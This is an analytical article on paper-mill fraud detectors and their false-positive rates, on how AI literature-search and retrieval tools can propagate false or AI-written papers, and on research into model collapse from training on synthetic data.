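The answer depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, quotes an estimate by Adam Day, whose company Clear Skies develops tools for spotting fake papers. Day thinks mills produced up to 2 percent of all papers in 2022, about 3 percent in biology and medicine, and possibly much more in cancer research. Scancar and colleagues use 10 percent as an example. With the published results for their tool, the formula gives:

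| Share of papers from mills | Specificity | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 96% | 40% |
| 3% | 99% | 73% |
| 10% | 96% | 71% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% |

We can also work backwards from the 9.87 percent of papers that the tool flagged. If its specificity is 96 percent, about 7 percent of the papers came from mills and the tool wrongly flagged 98,000. If its specificity is 99 percent, about 10 percent came from mills and the tool wrongly flagged some 24,000.

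Both calculations assume that the tool classifies ordinary papers as accurately as it classified the controls, which weren't ordinary. To avoid including undetected mill papers, Scancar and colleagues chose the controls mainly from four prestigious journals and from authors in Sweden, Finland, Norway and Taiwan. An honest but routine paper from a busy hospital may look more like a mill's template. If the tool wrongly flagged one honest paper in ten, it would flag about 10 percent of the literature even if there were no fraud. The low rate in the early 2000s suggests that the tool makes fewer mistakes than that, but research topics and writing habits have changed since then.

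A second, unrelated test can clear most of the honest papers that the first one flagged. In the first example, if investigators ran another test with the same accuracy on the 925 flagged papers, it would flag 405 of the 450 fraudulent papers and about 24 of the 475 honest ones, so 94 percent of the papers that failed both tests would be fraudulent. This works only if the two tests make different mistakes. An image search or a check of the authors' network would therefore be a better second test than another text classifier trained on the same retractions.

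### New styles and honest authors

A classifier trained on known fraud learns what past fraud looked like. Journals often take years to retract a paper, and most of the retracted papers in the training set appeared between 2013 and 2023. A mill that switches to new wording may escape detection until journals have retracted enough of its new papers to train another classifier. The cancer tool flagged slightly fewer papers after 2022. Scancar and colleagues suggest that publishers may have begun to keep mills out, mills may have changed their templates after the rise of AI, or PubMed may not yet have listed all the recent papers. The tool can't distinguish between publishers blocking mill papers and mills evading detection.

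Detecting AI-written text wouldn't be enough to identify paper mills, because honest researchers use language models too. Suppose mills produce 5 percent of papers and use AI for 90 percent of them, while honest authors use it to write or polish 40 percent of theirs. A perfect AI detector would then flag 42.5 percent of all papers, and only about one in nine of those would come from a mill. Real detectors also make mistakes, though Pangram's made few on conference reviews from before ChatGPT, and even a perfect one wouldn't show whether a paper's data were real. Researchers who write in a second language have particularly good reasons to have a model polish their English, so a journal that treated AI prose as a sign of fraud would suspect them most.

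The cancer tool raises a similar worry about authors in China. It flagged 36 percent of papers whose first author worked there, compared with 2 percent for the United States. Authors in China may well buy more mill papers, but the tool may also have learned to associate a Chinese style of English with fraud. Scancar and colleagues are somewhat reassured that 90 percent of the mill papers it missed came from China, compared with 47 percent of all papers in the tests. But about half of the test papers were controls, and few of those seem to have come from China. If so, roughly 90 percent of all the mill papers in the tests were Chinese, and the tool missed Chinese and other mill papers at similar rates. Similar miss rates are weak evidence of how often the tool flags honest Chinese papers. Measuring that would require a large set of Chinese papers that people had verified as genuine.

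Three journals are trying the tool on submissions. People make the final decisions, and the journals don't reject a paper because of a flag alone. They don't tell authors about flags, because mills could use the information to change their templates. The secrecy makes sense, but it gives honest authors no chance to explain when their papers get extra scrutiny.

Paper mills that exploit open data also harm honest researchers who use it. Byrne and Stender (2025), in *More science friction for less science fiction*, note that formulaic NHANES manuscripts have reportedly overwhelmed some journals. Publishers have begun to discourage papers based on such datasets, which affects researchers with a good question and a careful analysis.

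### What stays in the record

Papers that detectors miss remain available to search tools and to developers who collect training data. If the cancer tool catches 87 percent of mill papers, it missed roughly 24,000 to 35,000 of them. Most of the papers it caught also remain available, because flagging a paper doesn't remove it. Journals had retracted only 28.7 percent of the suspected mill papers that Richardson and colleagues could find in OpenAlex. Anton Sokolov, who studies retractions at Tallinn University of Technology, told an Estonian broadcaster that journals now retract about two papers in every 1,000 a year. In Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026), he says this rate measures "cleanup", not how much bad research remains. That rate is a tenth of Day's upper estimate for the share of 2022 papers that mills produced.

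A system that treats citations as a sign of quality may even rate mill papers above average. 许 (2026), in *论文工厂造假论文引用量是真论文的两倍* ("Paper-mill fakes are cited twice as often as real papers"), describes a study by Adrian Barnett, one of the cancer tool's developers, and his team. The tool flagged 4,085 of 33,159 papers in 20 leading cancer journals. The flagged papers received up to twice as many citations as the rest, many of them from other flagged papers. Barnett says the mills' customers get a high citation count as part of their purchase.

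Day objected that false positives might have affected the result. Barnett replied that some flagged papers may be genuine but that the sample is too large for them to change the overall pattern. However, a large sample doesn't correct systematic errors. If the tool tends to flag papers on a fashionable topic, honest papers on that topic would also cite one another and collect many citations. Rediff's *Study Uncovers Widespread Citation Manipulation By Research Paper Mills* (2026) reports that the flagged papers had fewer readers than the others. This is harder to explain by a fashionable topic, which should attract more readers.

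Suspected paper-mill papers also reach people who make practical decisions. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) describes an analysis of nearly 2,000 papers linked to one suspected mill, the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. Patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents often cited these papers.

A model trained on citation data, as Scientific Judge was, could learn to prefer the kind of work that mills promote. Reese Richardson says in Mapping Ignorance's *Organized scientific fraud is on the rise* that nobody knows which papers will train future models, "which then will be used to write more papers". Spick and colleagues write that models trained on corrupted literature "will propagate false science", but they didn't test any model.

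## Whether AI search tools pass false material on

A false paper does little harm if nobody finds it. Literature tools determine which papers a researcher sees, so the harm depends partly on whether those tools rank false or AI-written material above sound work.

### From a question to an answer

OpenScholar, the tool that answered a researcher's question in the first section, is a useful example because its developers at the University of Washington and Ai2, a research institute, published details of how it works. Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026) announced that *Nature* had accepted the paper about OpenScholar and that the work led to the report-writing feature in Asta, one of Ai2's current research tools.

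OpenScholar (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) searches a collection of 45 million open-access papers, split into 234 million passages of up to 250 words. A program called a retriever converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When someone asks a question, the retriever converts it in the same way and picks the 100 passages whose numbers are closest. OpenScholar adds results from a web search and from Semantic Scholar, where it takes the ten most-cited papers for each keyword.

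A slower program, the reranker, then processes each passage together with the question and scores the passage's relevance. The final ranking also gives weight to citation counts and includes at most three passages from any one paper. A language model uses the top passages to draft an answer with citations. It writes up to three comments on its draft, searches again if a comment points out a gap, and revises. Finally, it checks that the retrieved passages support the claims that need a citation.

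No step tests whether a paper is true. If a fabricated trial reports that a drug halves the risk of stroke, a passage from the trial is still relevant to a question about the drug and still supports the sentence that cites it. The answer could get a perfect score for citation accuracy and mislead the reader.

Giving weight to citation counts puts a new AI-written preprint at a disadvantage because it has no citations. But it would also raise the ranking of the highly cited papers that Adrian Barnett's team flagged as likely paper-mill products.

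Asai and colleagues trained OpenScholar's reranker on relevance scores from Llama 3, a language model made by Meta. A later version of Llama wrote the sample answers used to train OpenScholar's own small model and also filtered them for quality.

OpenScholar is clearly better at finding real papers than GPT-4o without a search tool, which fabricated citations in 78 to 90 percent of cases. OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as those of human experts. Sixteen scientists preferred its answers to expert-written ones 51 percent of the time when it used its own small model and 70 percent of the time when it used GPT-4o. The developers nevertheless stress that such systems cannot fully automate literature synthesis, according to a Nature Asia press release (2026).

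### Source bias

A retriever might also rank AI-written text above human-written text with the same content. Dai and colleagues, who named this effect "source bias" in 2024, had Llama 2 rewrite human-written passages without changing the meaning. They put both versions into one collection and found that retrievers tended to rank the AI version higher. If literature tools do the same, an AI-written summary of an experiment could appear above the paper that reported it.

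AI-written text usually has low perplexity, meaning that a language model would have predicted most of its words. Wang, Dai and colleagues proposed in 2025 that this could be the explanation. Retrievers are built from language models, so they might have inherited a tendency to score predictable text as relevant.

Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, point instead to how developers train retrievers. Developers usually start by training the retriever on raw text, from which it learns which passages belong together. They then fine-tune it on questions paired with correct passages, most often from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions. Earlier studies had tested retrievers only after both stages.

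Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before and after fine-tuning. They used two collections in which every passage had a human and an AI version: SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and NQ320K, which pairs Google searches with Wikipedia passages. The table shows how often Contriever, a widely used retriever, put the human or the AI version of a correct passage at the top of its results.

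| Contriever's fine-tuning | SciFact, human version first | SciFact, AI version first | NQ320K, human version first | NQ320K, AI version first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 22.7% | 23.5% | 19.6% |
| MS MARCO | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |
| Human passages from the same collection | 26.0% | 30.7% | 41.7% | 14.6% |
| AI rewrites of those passages | 20.0% | 36.0% | 22.1% | 36.7% |

Xion and Nejdl found that the retriever Contriever favoured human text, while a version fine-tuned on the MS MARCO dataset favoured AI text. They conclude that fine-tuning on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI text, but their other results are more mixed. They tested four retrievers on two collections, and seven of the eight combinations favoured AI text after fine-tuning, but in three of the eight the retriever had leaned further towards AI text before it. The three retrievers that Xion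 and Nejdl fine-tuned themselves also became worse at finding the correct passage, in both its human and AI versions, so their preferences may not carry over to a well-trained tool.

The comparison between the last two rows is more convincing, because only the authorship of the training passages differs. In all eight combinations, the retriever favoured AI text more after training on AI rewrites than after training on the human originals. This suggests a small loop within search. If developers train retrievers on a record that contains more AI writing, the retrievers may rank AI writing higher, and more of it will then reach readers. However, the experiment compared all-human with all-AI training, so it doesn't show how much AI text a mixed training set would need to produce this effect.

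Predictability was a poor explanation. Xion and Nejdl checked whether the retriever scored the version it found more predictable higher in each pair of passages. Contriever did so in 42 percent of SciFact pairs, and in 46 percent after training on MS MARCO, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. To measure predictability, they had to attach a word-predicting component from another model to the retriever. The two parts had not been trained together, so the measurement may be noisy, but a strong effect should still have been visible.

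It is unclear whether OpenScholar has this bias. Its retriever is a version of Contriever with extra training on scientific papers and no supervised fine-tuning at that stage, which is mildly reassuring. Its reranker is a different model, which these studies did not test. Source bias also concerns style rather than truth, so a tool that prefers the AI version of an accurate abstract passes on no error, although it may send readers and citations to the wrong paper.

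### When AI text fills the pool

In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) of NAVER, a South Korean search company, studied what happens as AI text becomes more common in the collection that a tool searches. They describe a decline in two stages. First, well-written AI articles crowd out other sources while answers remain accurate. Then false or malicious material gets into the results.

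The researchers took 1,000 questions from MS MARCO and collected ten web pages for each through Google. They then added AI-written articles one at a time, up to 20 per question, until these made up two thirds of the pool. In one version, GPT-5-nano, a small model, wrote each article by combining several of the web pages into polished text. In the other, it wrote each article without the web pages and then replaced facts with plausible errors.

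Two programs ranked the results. BM25 is a standard keyword formula that scores a page by how often it contains the words of the question, with more weight on rare words. The other ranker was GPT-5-nano itself. The table shows how much of the top ten was AI-written:

| AI share of the pool | Ranker | Top ten, polished articles | Top ten, falsified articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | BM25 | 68% | 24% |
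| 50% | GPT-5-nano | 76% | under 0.1% |
| 67% | BM25 | 81% | 19% |
| 67% | GPT-5-nano | 80% | 0.1% |

Both rankers gave the polished articles more than their share of the top ten results. The accuracy of the final answers stayed at 68 percent with BM25 and rose from 68 to 70 percent with GPT-5-nano. It helps explain this result that 67 percent of the polished articles contained the correct answer, compared with 52 percent of the original web pages. The drawback is that all ten results may derive from the same few pages. A reader would see ten sources in agreement, much as readers of the beta-amyloid literature saw dozens of papers that rested on a handful of experiments.

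The result for falsified articles looks encouraging for tools like OpenScholar, which use a model to rank passages. Falsified articles made up as much as a quarter of the top ten results when BM25 did the ranking, but GPT-5-nano kept almost all of them out. Even with BM25, the model that wrote the answers hardly ever cited a falsified article, and accuracy fell only from 68 to 66 percent.

But GPT-5-nano was probably not detecting falsehoods. A stronger model judged that 38 percent of the falsified articles still gave the correct answer, and GPT-5-nano excluded nearly all of those too. It may have rejected them for their clickbait style, or because they were less relevant than articles assembled from Google's top results. A fabricated paper written in sober academic prose has neither weakness. A better test would change only one fact in a good article.

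Yu and colleagues also tested the two stages separately, so their experiment does not show that the first leads to the second. A tool that already relies on AI text might, however, be slower to detect a drop in quality.

### When a model retrieves its own articles

Yu and colleagues wrote all their AI articles before the experiment began, whereas Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, fed each round of answers into the next. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing an answer from retrieved documents.) Druck and Smith work for Graphite Growth, a marketing company that offers a tool for tracking the prompts people give to AI systems. Its customers care about how chatbots choose what to mention, which may explain the choice of questions.

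Most of the questions asked for comparisons, such as who the best streamers on the video site Twitch are. The rest asked for general advice, such as how to improve one's personal branding. None of the examples is scientific. Druck and Smith left out questions with a single factual answer because the responses would already agree.

For each question, they collected the web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. It then expanded one or more of its answers into online articles, which became sources for the next round. Druck and Smith tried three designs:

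- In Replace All, the model's own articles replaced every source after the first round.
- In Replace One, a new article replaced one original source in each round.
- In Search, new articles joined the originals in a pool, and a search tool picked the most relevant extracts.

Druck and Smith counted a simulation as collapsed if all ten answers to a comparison question named the same things, or if all the sampled answers to an advice question paraphrased one another. By this measure, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (80 percent) collapsed. About 8 percent already met the definition in the first round, before the model saw any of its own articles. In the largest run of the Search design, which is the most realistic design, the share of collapsed comparison questions rose from 7 to 74 percent. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all showed the effect, and it did not appear when Druck and Smith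 added no new articles.

In Replace One, changing a single source raised the share of comparison questions that had collapsed from 3 percent to 23 percent. The model cited its own articles at a rate of 38.9 percent, compared with 9.4 percent for original pages that a detector classed as AI-written and 7.4 percent for human-written ones. The difference therefore came from whether the article was based on the model's own answer, as AI authorship in general had little effect.

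Druck and Smith suspect that models favour their own work. A simpler explanation is that an article written to answer a particular question answers it better than a page written for some other purpose. They tried to rule out that explanation by comparing only sources that GPT-5.2 had given top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The model's own articles still had a citation rate of 38.2 percent, against 13.3 percent for the originals. Quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, though this conclusion relies on one model's marks. The experiment can't distinguish a preference for the model's style from a preference for its opinions.

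The simulations probably exaggerate the danger for science because Druck and Smith, to keep the design simple, added no new human writing to the pool. In research, new experiments keep arriving, and some contradict earlier findings. Collapse also means agreement, not error, so a tool that always gave the same correct answer would count as collapsed. The closest scientific equivalent is a question of judgment, such as which approaches to a disease look most promising. If a tool always listed the same five, and review articles written with its help fed back into its index, researchers could stop considering a sixth that no one had refuted. OpenScholar's limit of three passages per paper would not prevent this, since the repetition would come from many papers. Unlike collapse through training, this narrowing would also require no change to the model.

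### Vegetative electron microscopy

All these experiments used artificial collections. Two cases from real publishing come closer to showing the feedback loop, and the older one began with a mistake by scanning software.

The term "vegetative electron microscopy" refers to a technique that does not exist. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace it to 1950s papers in *Bacteriological Reviews*, which was printed in two columns. Software read straight across the gap and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron microscopy" in the next. The phrase then appeared in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, apparently through a mistranslation. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common method.

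A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper in 2022 and reported it on PubPeer (Retraction Watch, 2025). The paper matched a Telegram advertisement selling places in its author list. Springer Nature retracted the paper in 2024. Elsevier at first defended the phrase in another paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although that paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. The publisher later issued a correction. By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase.

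Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" by giving them snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it years later. The researchers compared what developers had disclosed about their training data and identified Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, as the most likely source.

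This is good evidence that an error passed from the scientific record into language models and persisted through several generations. It is weaker evidence that a model would use the phrase unprompted, because a snippet from one of the original papers is an unusually strong hint.

It is a guess that language models passed the phrase back into papers. The phrase and language models both became more common in the 2020s, but nobody has shown that any of the 22 papers got it from a model. Many of the papers had authors in Iran, who could have made the same translation mistake again, or a paper mill could have reused a template. Even a very strange error doesn't prove copying. This phrase looks as useful for tracing copying as İlter's chimeric references, but it seems to have arisen twice, once from a scanning error and again from a translation mistake over a single dot.

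### Bixonimania

In the other case, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, deliberately invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. In early 2024, her team described it in two blog posts and two preprints. She explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that they left plenty of warnings. The lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser", the listed university did not exist, the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated outright that it was made up.

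Chatbots have described bixonimania, an invented disease, as real. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* quotes answers from April 2024. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light. Some of these answers were to questions that named the disease, which makes them less worrying, but others were to questions about discoloured eyelids and blue light. Osmanovic Thunström found that a chatbot given only the symptoms suggested allergies and conjunctivitis first, and reached bixonimania after ruling out the alternatives.

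She presents the experiment as a lesson about training data. The dates suggest search mattered more, at least at first. Training a new model takes months, but the chatbots were describing bixonimania within weeks of the first blog post. They had probably found the posts or the first preprint on the web, as the second preprint didn't appear until May.

A journal article soon cited that second preprint. In *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact*, published in the peer-reviewed medical journal *Cureus*, Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra (2024) studied 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes. They described bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition, linked to blue light, and said research on the mechanism was under way. Their reference list gives the preprint's full title, which ends with "An RCT with an r-BS design". *Cureus* retracted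 the paper in March 2026, 16 months after publishing it.

Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American that the citation made chatbots treat the disease as more real. If she is right, a journal's mistake reinforced the chatbots' mistake, which would be an important part of the loop. But she gave no measurements. To test the claim, she would have needed to ask the same chatbots the same questions before and after November 2024, and to account for changes in the models.

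It is also unclear how Banchhor and colleagues found the preprint. A chatbot may have suggested it, or they may have found it in an ordinary search for papers on blue light and dark circles. In the second case, people passed the error on without help from AI.

### The missing link

Neither case began with an AI-written item, and both break off at the same point:

| Link in the loop | Vegetative electron microscopy | Bixonimania |
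|---|---|---|
| An AI system wrote the original error | No, it came from scanning and translation | No, researchers invented it |
| The error entered the scientific record | Yes | Yes, in preprints |
| A later AI system repeated it | Yes, in completion tests | Yes, in answers to users |
| A later paper repeated it | Yes | Yes, in one journal article |
| The AI system's output caused that repetition | Not shown | Not shown |

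The gap in the last row fits the survey by Wang and colleagues, which concluded that nobody has traced a full path. Researchers could close part of the gap with OpenScholar, because Ai2 has made its models, index and data public. They could ask a question many times, delete one AI-written paper from the index, and then ask it many more times. If a claim appeared regularly in the first set of answers but never in the second, the paper must have been responsible. Following the claim into a new publication would be harder, because authors would have to keep the answers they received and let others compare them with what they wrote.

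## Whether training on AI-written text degrades models

Training on AI-written text could cause model collapse, in which successive generations of models first lose rare cases and then become less accurate. Researchers agree that a model trained only on its predecessor's output gets worse, but they disagree about what happens when the training data still includes human-written text, which is much closer to what developers do.

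### The 2024 experiment

The idea became widely known through *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block with 64 tokens of its own. The continuations formed a synthetic (model-generated) dataset the same size as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on this dataset and repeated the process.

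They then measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Fine-tuning on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34, and training on synthetic text raised it again. *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) points out that in the preprint version of the experiment, perplexity rose and then levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's. When a random tenth of the original data stayed in each generation's training set, performance fell only slightly.

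The text deteriorated more visibly. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with muddled sentences about churches, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some that it would never have produced.

Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss of variety worse because it looks for the most probable continuation and passes over unusual ones. Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* that cautious settings like this remove rare cases from the next model's training text.

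### Why the spread shrinks

The simplest case of collapse involves a normal distribution (a bell curve) rather than a language model. Suppose we draw n samples from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² (a measure of spread), and fit a new normal distribution to them. We then draw n new samples from the fitted distribution, discard the old ones and fit again.

The maximum-likelihood fit, which makes the samples as probable as possible, sets the new variance to the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean, x̄. This tends to be too small, because x̄ lies in the middle of the samples and μ usually doesn't:

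average of (x − μ)² = average of (x − x̄)² + (x̄ − μ)².

The left side has an expected value of σ², and the last term has an expected value of σ²/n. The expected variance of the fit is therefore σ²(1 − 1/n). Every generation loses the same fraction again, so after t generations

expected variance = σ²(1 − 1/n)^t.

With n = 100, each generation loses an average of 1 percent of the variance, so after 100 generations an average of 0.99^100, or about 37 percent, is left. A few runs that keep much more variance raise that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13 percent.

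The mean also drifts, because each generation starts from the slightly wrong mean of the one before. After 100 generations, its expected squared distance from μ is 63 percent of σ², which equals the average loss in variance. Separate chains of models would therefore narrow around different values.

The theorem in the *Nature* paper uses a corrected estimate of variance that is right on average. The variance still shrinks to zero in practically every run because random gains and losses multiply, so a 10 percent rise followed by a 10 percent fall leaves 99 percent of the starting value. In the master's thesis *Context Collapse*, Ott (2025) proves that simple models like this one collapse unless the amount of data grows fast enough or old data stay in use.

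This takes a very long time with realistic amounts of data. With n samples, the expected variance halves after about 0.69n generations, which is 69 generations for 100 samples and 690,000 for a million. Schaeffer and colleagues made a similar calculation for a model that copies the frequencies of separate items, and concluded that humanity could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of total collapse.

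### Why rare cases go first

Rare cases can disappear much sooner. If a case makes up a share p of the data, a sample of n items misses it with probability (1 − p)^n. In a sample of 1,000, a case that makes up one in 1,000 items has a 37 percent chance of being absent. For a case that makes up one in 100, the chance is about one in 23,000. If the next model learns only from that sample and copies its frequencies, a missing case can never come back.

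The normal distribution shows the same pattern. Suppose the variance has fallen to 37 percent of its original value and the mean has not changed. Values more than one original standard deviation from the mean are then about a third as common as before. Values more than three original standard deviations away have gone from one in 370 to about one in 1.4 million.

A bigger dataset protects anything that makes up a fixed share of it, but not an item that appears only once. That item has a 37 percent chance of being left out of the next sample of the same size, whether the dataset contains a thousand items or a trillion. A model can therefore lose obscure facts while its average performance holds up. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) found in *A Tale of Tails* that models can also unlearn skills this way, and tested their theory on arithmetic and on text from the language model Llama 2.

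### Replacing old data or adding to it

In the calculations above, each generation's data replaces the data of the one before. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) thought this unrealistic, because old text stays on the internet when new text appears. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, they compared training on only the new data with training on the old and new data together.

They analysed linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. In each generation, the fitted line produces new data points with fresh noise. If these replace the old points, each generation adds the same amount of error, so the error after t generations is t times that of the first. If the data accumulate, generation i supplies only a share 1/i of the training set. Its noise moves the fitted line by 1/i as much, and because the error is squared, it adds 1/i² as much error. The total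 is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

| Generation | Error if data are replaced | Error if data accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 1.63 |

(The error of the first generation counts as 1.)

Small language models behaved similarly. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Error rose over the generations when synthetic stories replaced the originals, but stayed level or fell when synthetic stories were added to the originals. The difference wasn't mainly due to the larger training set, because models trained on equally large datasets of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

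These results are good evidence that keeping the original data matters, but weaker evidence about rare cases. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data were already uniform. In an experiment with pictures of faces, error kept rising slowly even when data accumulated. The models still produced the main differences between faces, such as gender, but seemed to stop producing glasses and accessories.

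A limit of 1.64 is also less reassuring when compared with the improvement that new real data would bring. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) found the same limit for a simpler task, estimating an average, when only the first round of data was real. After 100 rounds with accumulated synthetic data, the squared error was 1.63 times its starting value. If every round had brought real data, it would have fallen to one hundredth of its starting value. Even keeping the first estimate and ignoring all the synthetic data would have been better, because it would have left the error unchanged.

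### Strong model collapse

A few months after that reply, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reported that a training set with as little as 1 percent synthetic data can still cause collapse. They also studied linear regression. With n examples, d coefficients to estimate, noise σ² and a small ratio of d to n, the error on real data is roughly

σ²d/n + s²c²,

where s is the synthetic share of the training set and c² measures how far the rule behind the synthetic data differs from the true one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't, because more data with the same mixture repeat the same mistake. It contains the square of s because the synthetic data pull the fitted line a fraction s of the way towards the wrong rule, and the error is squared.

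Suppose σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1, and 10 percent of the data are synthetic. With 10,000 examples, the error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With a million, it is 0.0001 + 0.01 = 0.0101. A hundred times as much data about halves the error, whereas with clean data the error would fall to a hundredth. If only 1 percent of the data are synthetic, the second term is 0.0001, which hardly matters until the rest of the error is about as small, so "collapse" overstates the effect of 1 percent synthetic data in this example.

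Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model, on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. With moderate amounts of synthetic text, the models improved more slowly as training data was added. The researchers expect the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't run far enough to show that. In their theory, poor synthetic data often harms larger models more, although beyond a certain size this effect can reverse.

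### How both results can be true

The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked whether error keeps growing from one generation to the next, and showed that it stays below an upper limit if old data remain. Dohmatob and colleagues asked whether more data can reduce the error to zero, and showed that it stays above a minimum if a fixed share of the data follows a wrong rule.

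The two groups also made different assumptions about the synthetic data. In the accumulation model, the synthetic data come from a line fitted to real data, so they are wrong only by that line's error, which is small if the first dataset was large. In the formula for strong collapse, c² stays the same however much data the developer collects. Dohmatob and colleagues also showed that if each round mixes real data with output from the latest model, the remaining mismatch is multiplied by s² every round. With half the data synthetic, a quarter of the original mismatch is left after one round and a sixteenth after two. More data then help again, although in their experiments this method still did worse than training on the real data alone.

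Much of the remaining dispute is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of it in 28 papers. One study of an image generator found that error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The study counted this as collapse because it defined collapse as any increase in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data prevents collapse, because they counted only error that grows without limit.

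### When real data keep arriving

Science keeps producing new data. Training on model output alone doesn't reflect this, nor does adding model output to a single real dataset. In *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, Wang, Niu and Li (2026) analysed training in which each round adds new real data and new output from the latest model to everything collected before. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the model converges to the true distribution as long as some share of the data added in each round is real.

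The share of real data determines how fast the error is guaranteed to fall. If the error with clean data falls in proportion to t^(−0.5), where t is the number of rounds, halving it takes four times as many rounds. The guarantee is the same as with clean data when the real share is above one half. When the real share is 10 percent, the guarantee is only t^(−0.1), and halving the error takes 1,024 times as many rounds. Amin and colleagues found the same rates for estimating an average, and proved that ordinary averaging is actually this slow in that case. So a model with a small share of real data avoids getting worse but may learn almost nothing new.

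Wang, Niu and Li also tested a language model with 125 million parameters over 50 rounds of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text. With no real text, the variety of its output fell almost to zero. With 10 percent real text, its output stayed varied and its predictions of real text kept improving. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small model, and the usual way of training language models doesn't meet the conditions of the proof.

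*Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work implied, and that a small fixed share is not enough. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) lists experiments mixing human and synthetic data that found serious harm, partial protection, full protection and even benefit. There is probably no single safe percentage of human data, because it would depend on the model, the quality of the synthetic data and what counts as collapse.

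Some tasks have a sharper threshold, such as classification, where a model learns to sort examples into two groups. Amin and colleagues studied a case where, in each round, some labels are correct and the rest come from the previous model. The standard method, which picks the rule that fits the most labels, can stop improving if more than half of the labels come from earlier models. For example, if the previous model mislabels one kind of example and supplies 60 percent of the new labels, most labels for that kind are wrong, so the best-fitting rule repeats the mistake. They proved that other methods can learn the correct rule at any level of contamination, but the proof ignores how much computation these methods need, so they may not be practical.

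### Models that learn from one another

A developer's training data contain text from many companies' models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent this as a network in which an arrow from one model to another means the second trains on the first's output. Real data and models that never change count as stable sources. Models that learn only from one another, with no path from a stable source, drift further and further from the truth.

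A model can collapse even if most of its data are real. In one example, three models train on each other's output without any real data, and a fourth trains on a mixture of real data and output from one of the three. The fourth collapses too, because the three models' errors keep growing and it takes in a fixed share of them every round. In another example, a model trains entirely on synthetic data and stays stable, because the model it learns from relies only on stable sources.

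Wu and colleagues count a model as collapsed if the ratio of its error to that of a model trained on the same amount of real data grows without limit as training rounds continue. Commercial models go through few generations, and people select and edit much of their output before anyone trains on it. Still, the result shows why the share of human text in a developer's own dataset is not enough to judge safety, since the source of the remaining text also matters.

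### Checking and selecting what goes in

Developers rarely train on raw model output. They can filter it first, and Wang, Niu and Li cite work by Feng and colleagues (2025), which found that verification reduces collapse if it is effective enough. A filter that passes a share a of true items and a share b of false ones multiplies the ratio of false to true items by b/a, so it lowers that ratio only if b is less than a.

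If a fifth of a model's statements are false, a filter that passes 90 percent of true statements and 30 percent of false ones reduces the false share to about 8 percent. If the next model reproduced that rate and its output went through the same filter, about 3 percent would be false. A filter that passes true and false statements equally often leaves the error rate unchanged, however strict it is. Repeated filtering therefore lowers the error rate only if the filter can tell true from false and each generation adds fewer new errors than the filter removes. A filter that shares the model's blind spots passes the errors the model is most likely to make as often as it passes true statements.

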